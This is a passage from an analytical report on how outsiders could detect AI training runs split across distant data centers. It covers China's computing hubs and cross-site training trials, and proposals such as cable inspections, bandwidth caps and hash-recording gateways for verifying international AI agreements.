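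Three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The other five are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia, Inner Mongolia and the Chengdu–Chongqing area. *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论* (梁, 杨 and colleagues, 2024), a paper on sending data over long distances, puts the hubs more than 1,000 kilometers apart. It cites a 2023 government policy that calls for high bandwidth, low, steady delay, and trunk lines between the hubs and places outside them.

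Promotional accounts sometimes reveal roughly how much a route can carry. On the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu), a member of the team building the Guizhou hub describes direct lines to 24 cities and a new cable from Guiyang through Guilin to Guangzhou, with 33 percent less delay than before. A company near Guangzhou could supposedly send a petabyte to Guizhou over this route in a few minutes. If that means five minutes, the rate is

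8,000 terabits / 300 seconds ≈ 27 Tbps

or about half of what Meta puts on one fiber pair. It is also four times what synchronous training of a 2-trillion-parameter model needs when each exchange takes five seconds. The figure may describe the whole cable rather than anything one customer could rent, but it suggests that this route is big enough for a large training run.

According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers want people to use computing power as easily as they switch on a light. The government would therefore link two hubs whether or not anyone trained a model across them. In the odds formula for new American routes, the probability of a cable would be almost the same with or without a shared training run, so finding one would barely change the odds.

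### Scattered chips

American companies split training runs mainly because they can't get enough power at one site. Chinese companies are also short of chips. *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (杨, 2026), an article in the China Securities Journal, reports that Tencent's capital spending grew only 3 percent in 2025, less than planned, and that its president said the company couldn't buy the GPUs it wanted for a long time.

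*AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on multi-site training from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes China's supply of advanced computing as small, mixed and scattered. It attributes this to foreign export restrictions, the many competing types of Chinese chip, and local governments that each built their own centers. It proposes a national pool, in which software could split one training job among centers with different owners and different chips. Liu, the laboratory's chief scientist, also wants better networks to make up for the shortage of computing power.

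Because pooling is official policy, an analyst should start with higher odds that two Chinese centers share some training job. But most of these jobs would be small. According to the white paper, a typical customer would be a company that adapts an existing model to its own data, using a few dozen chips for perhaps three days.

The white paper describes a different market for the largest models. The developer picks two or three centers, preferably in the same city and with the same chips, and connects them with direct fiber or a reserved circuit. The parties sign the contract offline, and the customer may understand the hardware better than the seller. The runs of most interest to a foreign government are therefore the least likely to use the national pool. Purple Mountain Laboratories is promoting the pool, so it has little reason to exaggerate this limit.

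### The Future Network Test Facility

In December 2025, several news outlets reported that China had joined distant computing centers into something like one machine. They were describing the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). The plan for it is older than today's large language models. China's cabinet put the project on a list of major scientific facilities in 2013, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), and construction began in earnest in 2020.

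The facility reaches 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical transmission lines, according to *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (金, 2025), a report from the state-run Science and Technology Daily. That is probably the length of the routes, because 55,000 kilometers of individual strands would make only about 380 kilometers of 144-strand cable. The facility can host 128 different networks and 4,096 tests at the same time, according to both that report and China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), so it was built for many users.

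At the opening on December 3, engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Hubei province in about 1.6 hours. The reports say the transfer would have taken 699 days over the traditional internet, but that implies a speed of 9.5 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. The 1.6 hours imply about 100 Gbps, the rate in the Tom's Hardware headline *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km*. The newspaper describes two channels of 50 Gbps each, one reserved and one ordinary, so the engineers may have counted both together.

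A second part of the demonstration is more relevant to training. When the engineers added 50 Gbps of competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell from 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps. A training run on a shared network could therefore have guaranteed capacity without dedicated fiber.

Liu, who also heads the facility, made the claims about training. He said that a model with around 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on the facility. The whole run would then take

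500,000 × 16 seconds = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

With competing traffic and no reserved capacity, he said, each step would take over 20 seconds longer, which would add almost four months. The newspaper also reported that computing centers pooled over 2,000 kilometers could reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center with the same amount of computing. Liu repeated that figure in October 2026 while arguing for a national network in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal.

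The 98 percent figure is plausible. Two percent of a 16-second step is 0.32 seconds, and light takes only 0.02 seconds to cross 2,000 kilometers of fiber and back. NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn kept more than 96 percent of its speed at half that distance. But the newspaper reports omit the number of chips and the capacity of the training link, and it is unclear whether the 98 percent and the 16 seconds come from the same test. The reports also don't claim that anyone finished a three-month run, so Liu may have extrapolated from a short one.

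No outsider seems to have checked either number. A national committee approved the facility and, according to the newspaper, found that the project had met its construction goals, but that doesn't confirm the training speed. The white paper, which has a chapter of tests, comes from Liu's own laboratory. Foreign outlets mostly relayed the claims. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) attributed the 98 percent to Liu, and Tom's Hardware called the facility an experimental research network, a more accurate description. An outside check may become possible, because the facility is meant to be open to research institutes and companies that want to test new technology.

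### Splitting a model by its layers

Google and NVIDIA kept one or more full copies of the model at each site. The white paper instead recommends pipeline parallelism between sites, with some layers at one site and the rest at another. The first site runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, which finishes the calculation and sends corrections back. The sites keep computing during the transfers, as in NVIDIA's test.

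For each token, the first site sends a list of numbers whose length depends on the model's design. The traffic per step in each direction is therefore

T × h × b

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, h the length of the list, and b the number of bits per number. A gradient exchange sends P × b, where P is the number of parameters. Splitting by layers therefore sends less data as long as T is smaller than P / h.

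For a model with 100 billion parameters and an illustrative 10,000 numbers per token, splitting the model by layers saves bandwidth for batches of up to 10 million tokens. With a batch of 1 million tokens and 16 bits per number, the sites would send each other 160 gigabits per step instead of 1.6 terabits. Spread over Liu's 16 seconds, that is 10 Gbps instead of 100. The white paper's estimate is tens of Gbps for one pipeline, and running several pipelines in parallel multiplies that. The advantage shrinks for the largest clusters because they usually train on larger batches.

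A link much too small for a gradient exchange might therefore still be enough for synchronous training. Splitting the model by layers also makes it clearer than usual whether two sites are working on one run, because neither site has a complete model and so neither can train without the other. With data parallelism, either site could continue alone with its own copy.

### The published trials

The white paper says that all three national carriers have tried training across sites, at distances from tens of kilometers to more than 1,000. It also complains that the organizations behind such trials make many announcements and disclose few details. These are the best-documented distances:

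| Who ran the test | Distance | What they tested | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km | Training on 1,024 GPUs | 3 percent loss of performance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom | 1,500 km | Training on different types of chip | No speed in the white paper |
| Liu's team | 2,000 km | Training of large models | 98 percent of one center's efficiency |
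| Liang's team | 2,100 km, Shenzhen to Zhongwei | Data transfer, not training | Close to the physical limits of the fiber |

*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test. This is the strongest evidence in the table because it passed a journal's peer review. Reviewers can catch errors in a method, though they rarely repeat the experiment. The abstract doesn't give the model's size or the link's bandwidth, and an outsider would need both to work out what a larger run requires. It also calls the system the first production deployment of training across data centers, although Gemini Ultra was trained that way earlier.

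Other Chinese researchers are working on training in which the sites don't wait for each other. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a national key laboratory and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes such a system for clusters with different chips. The team presented it at a conference in Washington State in May 2026. Papers like these help foreign analysts because they name the institutions and carriers involved and show what their engineers can do. But they cover only runs that researchers chose to publish, and the developer of a leading commercial model may not want to publish such a paper.

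### What each side could learn

A foreign analyst can assume that a fiber path connects any two of the hubs. Finding the path between two particular buildings is harder than in the United States, where researchers could use right-of-way records. Even if the analyst found it, the path would be weak evidence of a shared training run, because the government wants every large center to have one.

Capacity is harder to judge, but engineering papers and promotional claims like the one about Guizhou give the analyst some indication of it. Tenders might help more, because a carrier seeking bids on transmission equipment has to tell bidders roughly what it needs, which could reveal the data rate and the route. But the tender would describe a trunk line that serves many customers, and would not show any one customer's share.

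Foreign analysts have the most trouble identifying the user, though a company sometimes reveals its own presence at a site. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek advertised for a data-center engineer in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, and that Bloomberg's sources described a planned one-gigawatt site there. More than a dozen firms have projects in the same city, so a cable into Ulanqab could serve any of them. The job advertisement also doesn't mention a second site. An analyst would have no good way to tell whether the traffic was from training, or whether two sites were working on one run.

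The Chinese government could learn far more, since it can ask its own carriers who ordered a circuit, where it ends and how fast it is. In the white paper's design, the scheduling software receives a training job, divides the job's chips among the centers and reserves a network path with a set bandwidth and delay. For jobs in the national pool, the government might be able to answer all five questions from a log of those decisions, at least if the owners described the jobs honestly.

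The largest runs would probably bypass that software. On the same newspaper page as the Tencent interview, Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang says that a developer of large models could rent computing from his company and another provider, and use both together over a fast private network. He expects the customer, not the providers, to build the system that divides the work. The annual rent, apparently for this kind of private connection, has fallen from possibly more than a million yuan to 200,000 or 300,000 (about $30,000 to $45,000). In this arrangement, each provider would see half of the job, and the carrier would see a private line between two buildings. To see the whole job, the government would have to combine the records of all three companies or ask the developer.

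It is unclear how much of this the government already collects. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China Daily (2026) also described a national test platform for monitoring and scheduling at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. This monitoring could range from adding up each center's capacity to tracking individual jobs, and only job tracking would show a shared run. The ministry publishes only a single national total of computing power, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). A foreign analyst can't even tell from that total how much computing power each site has.

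## Proposals to monitor data-center links

Outside observers, such as a foreign analyst studying China's hubs or an official looking at two American campuses on a map, would learn much more if operators had to declare their sites and admit inspectors, as countries do under some arms-control treaties. An inspector can count the cables entering a building and look at the equipment at the end of each one. Researchers have proposed going further, by limiting how much data can leave a site or keeping a record of it. Most of these proposals are for international agreements to restrict large training runs, and no such agreement exists yet.

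### Counting the cables

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centers: satellite pictures, whistleblowers, energy use, customs data, financial records, national intelligence services, two kinds of automatic reports from chips, location tracking for chips, and inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The abstract lists ten, apparently because it leaves out national intelligence services and combines the two kinds of chip reports.

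None of the 12 covers links between sites. The closest is a chip that reports when it is connected to more chips than an agreement allows. Yet Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement might set a "networking limit" for data centers, and someone would have to check it.

Wasil and colleagues propose a form of financial intelligence in which banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. A government could extend this to payments for fiber, but probably wouldn't learn much. Wasil and colleagues concede that many AI-related purchases have other legitimate uses, and this is even more true of fiber than of AI chips. A payment to a carrier also doesn't show where the cable goes. That information is in the carrier's contract.

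Inspections are more promising. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors compare chips with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. They suggest scheduled or short-notice visits, or inspectors who stay at the site. As a precedent, they cite New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that allowed 18 inspections a year. Their checklist doesn't include cables, but inspectors already on site could easily check those too.

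At WhiteFiber's sites in Georgia, an inspector could read the link's actual capacity from the equipment, while outsiders can infer only a ceiling more than twice as high from the strand count. In Epoch AI's design, an inspector at any of the 23 sites would find 240 strands leading to each neighbor and 15,000 transceivers to light them. The inspector could answer the first two of the five questions, whether a link exists and how large it is, in one visit. The count would be less useful at a Google campus, because the company would have plenty of fiber there anyway.

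An undeclared cable would be much stronger evidence than a large declared one. In a construction boom, a new cable between two campuses barely changes the odds of a shared run. But once an operator has submitted a list meant to include all its cables, an unlisted one should be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of honest operators forget to list a cable and that half of operators breaking the agreement have an undeclared one. Finding one would then multiply the odds of a violation by 25, raising a probability of 20 percent to 86 percent.

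There could still be an innocent explanation, such as an old telephone line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could respond to ambiguous findings of any kind by asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary halt to the computers.

### Capping the connection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes making a shared run impractical, so that inspectors don't have to detect one. Engineers would divide a data center's chips into pods of about 128. Chips within a pod would keep their fast connections, often more than 400 gigabits per second, but each pod could exchange only about 1 megabit per second with everything outside it, including other pods in the same data center. Special network equipment with a physical switch would impose the cap.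 Inspectors would check the switch in person and by camera, without needing to see the model, the data or the code.

Monitoring links can distinguish shared training from serving users because text takes up far less data than gradients. The report uses Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, as its example. A pod that runs the model for users handles at most about 40,000 tokens per second, or 0.68 Mbps at 17 bits per token. A pod that trains the model with other pods has to send about 1 Tbps, roughly 1.5 million times as much.

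Low-communication training narrows this gap. The report assumes that such methods could make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Each pod would then send 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or about 105 Mbps, and the cap would still slow training about 100-fold. The assumption was reasonable for 2024. Covenant-72B's participants later cut their uploads about 4,300-fold compared with sending a full 32-bit gradient at every step. At 1 Mbps, each would have needed more than four hours to upload the results of 20 minutes of training, and about three days to download the other participants' results.

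The cap would also stop the layer-by-layer method that the Chinese white paper recommends. The report finds that a model split among 128 pods could process 12.5 tokens per second under the cap. Even if the pods compressed their data 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

A looser cap on the whole building would be much less burdensome, but it would stop only synchronous training. Under a cap of 1 Tbps per building, each exchange in synchronous training of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 32 seconds. A low-communication run of the same model would need an estimated 330 to 830 Gbps, which is under the cap.

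A building cap low enough to stop both methods would interfere with ordinary business. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that a data center with 100,000 GPUs could send its customers about 320 Gbps of text, which is close to the lower estimate for the training run. Nearly all of it is packaging, because chat services often send each token in a message of about 200 bytes. At 17 bits per token, the same text would take only 3.4 Gbps, so the cap could be far stricter if companies changed how they deliver text.

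The strict cap also has drawbacks. At 1 Mbps, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The report leaves the rules for these periods to future work. Pods that generate images or video would probably need an exemption and closer supervision. Even text might exceed the cap. If a GPU can produce 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, a pod would need about 4.4 Mbps without compression. They expect that software could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would bring this below 0.3 Mbps.

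A cap also wouldn't slow a campus that only generates synthetic text for a model being trained elsewhere, which is one of the jobs Microsoft's AI sites can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that caps would lose much of their effect if this kind of work came to dominate training. According to the paper, better training methods are unlikely to close the gap in data volume between gradients and text entirely, but regulators would probably have to adjust the limits over time. The paper estimates that the equipment could be ready in less than two years, without new AI chips.

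### Taps inside the cluster

Baker and colleagues propose using network taps to copy a random sample of the data that passes between racks or servers, and perhaps between individual chips. Secure computers would then check whether the sample matches the work the operator declared.

These taps would sit inside the cluster, not on the cable between two sites. They could still help answer the official's question, because gradients from another campus have to reach the chips. If a company declared two unrelated jobs but the sample at one campus contained gradients from the other, the declaration would be false.

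Operators would worry that the taps might be used to spy on them, and inspectors would worry that operators might tamper with the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan the devices, take a few apart and limit what the devices transmit. The inspectors could buy them from suppliers they trust, put them in cases that show whether they have been opened, and examine some of them at random. The inspectors would control the computers used for the analysis, and the operator would control what information left the room.

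Much of this doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues list suitable taps as an open problem, along with the trusted computers and software needed to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job. The most thorough taps would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chips. The working paper by Baker and colleagues had not gone through formal peer review.

### A gateway that keeps fingerprints

Cankaya and colleagues presented a more specific design at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They would put a device at the boundary between a data center's AI chips and the rest of the world. It would work like this:

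1. Data usually arrives encrypted, and the site's own equipment decrypts it. The device sits just behind that point, so it handles readable data. Outgoing data takes the same path in reverse.
2. The device standardizes the timing and addressing details of each packet, so that as little as possible leaves the site except the content it records.
3. It computes a hash of the content of each group of packets, for example 150 at a time. A hash is a short number, here 256 bits, that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can calculate the data from it.
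4. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors, over a separate fiber. The operator keeps the data itself.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which computes the hashes again and repeats the work that supposedly produced the data.

The inspectors don't have to check everything. If the operator misreported a fraction p of the records and the inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

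1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

The operator of a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of the disks at about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of what such a data center costs.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Glass splitters divide the light in the fiber, so each side gets its own copy of the signals to check. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. Inspectors could guess very short messages by hashing every possible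 word, but they couldn't do this with groups of 100 packets.

Both sides still have to trust the facility that repeats the work, which the paper leaves to other researchers. The inspectors also have to be sure that the data center has no other outside connection, so the device depends on the cable count and continued supervision of the building.

Nobody has built the device, but most of its parts exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to monitor trading. Other researchers have built equipment that standardizes traffic at 100 Gbps, while Cankaya and colleagues' own simulation, written in ordinary software, ran at about 39 Mbps. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

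### The gateway on a link between campuses

The design treats a company's links to its own sites as outside traffic, so it would cover a connection like the one between Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia. In one way, the device is better suited to shared training than to training at one site, because a run across two campuses has to send updates through both gateways for weeks or months. An undeclared run inside a single building might send out almost nothing until it finished, and Cankaya and colleagues say their device wouldn't directly prevent it.

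If the two gateways grouped the packets in the same way and both saw the data unencrypted, they could in principle produce matching hashes, which would prove that specific data left one campus and arrived at the other. Repeating a sample of the work could then show whether the data consisted of gradients, so inspectors could answer the fifth question without relying on the company's word.

The team sized its device for the text that customers receive, about 320 Gbps. Synchronous training of a 2-trillion-parameter model would send 20 times as much data. A 100-day run would produce about 6,900 petabytes in each direction, which would take roughly €120 million worth of disks to store at the paper's prices. A company with a cluster worth billions could afford this, though it would need many devices side by side.

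Delay could be a bigger problem. The device holds packets for perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds to standardize their timing. This would hardly matter between two sites that exchange gradients while the chips compute. But in Epoch AI's ring, a delay of 10 milliseconds at each of the 23 sites would add 0.23 seconds, doubling the length of the exchange.

Low-communication training would be easier to record but harder to notice, because it could send about as much data as a busy chat service. Inspectors would have to examine the contents of traffic samples instead of relying on volume. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could still hide other data in the text that the device records at about 40 Mbps, at most 2 percent of the bandwidth that Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed.

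### Chips before cables

| Proposal | What it relies on most | Role of network evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasil and colleagues | A combination of 12 methods | No method for links between sites |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Tracking chips from the factory onward | Caps are among the best options if countries need one soon |
| Baker and colleagues | Six separate layers of evidence | Taps are one layer, but not ready |
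| Cankaya and colleagues | A gateway at each declared site | The main evidence, but only where inspectors control the building |

The main reason to put chips first is that inspectors can only get network evidence from sites they know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that small data centers matter because training can be spread over many sites, and that governments probably could not reliably find a site with 5,000 chips, which draws only about six megawatts. Advanced chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Inspecting every large data center would also waste a lot of effort, because more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers used when the paper was written went to work other than AI.

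Baker and colleagues explain why better taps can't make up for poor chip records. A country that wants to break an agreement will do it where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose taps would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, but chip records would reveal only 40 percent of undeclared sites. The chance of catching a careful violator would be about 40 percent, even if taps caught 99 percent of violations at declared sites.

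They also consider security features built into the chips, which could eventually give the most exact evidence. Current chips are probably not secure enough, and millions could need replacing. They treat satellite pictures and open-source information, which supplied most of the evidence in the American cases, as supplements ranked below all six layers.

The proposals disagree somewhat about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects them to work well. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know and how loyal those people are, but note that these methods need no new technology. Rahman considers whistleblowers more reliable than monitoring internet traffic. A shared run should produce more potential whistleblowers than a run at one site, because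 it needs engineers at both campuses and on the network between them.

This ranking matters less for a domestic regulator who already knows where companies' campuses are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a focus on data centers may be enough when the other side isn't very hostile, as in domestic regulation. The regulator could start by requiring each company to list the cables at its large AI sites, with each cable's capacity and destination, and by sending someone to check the list.
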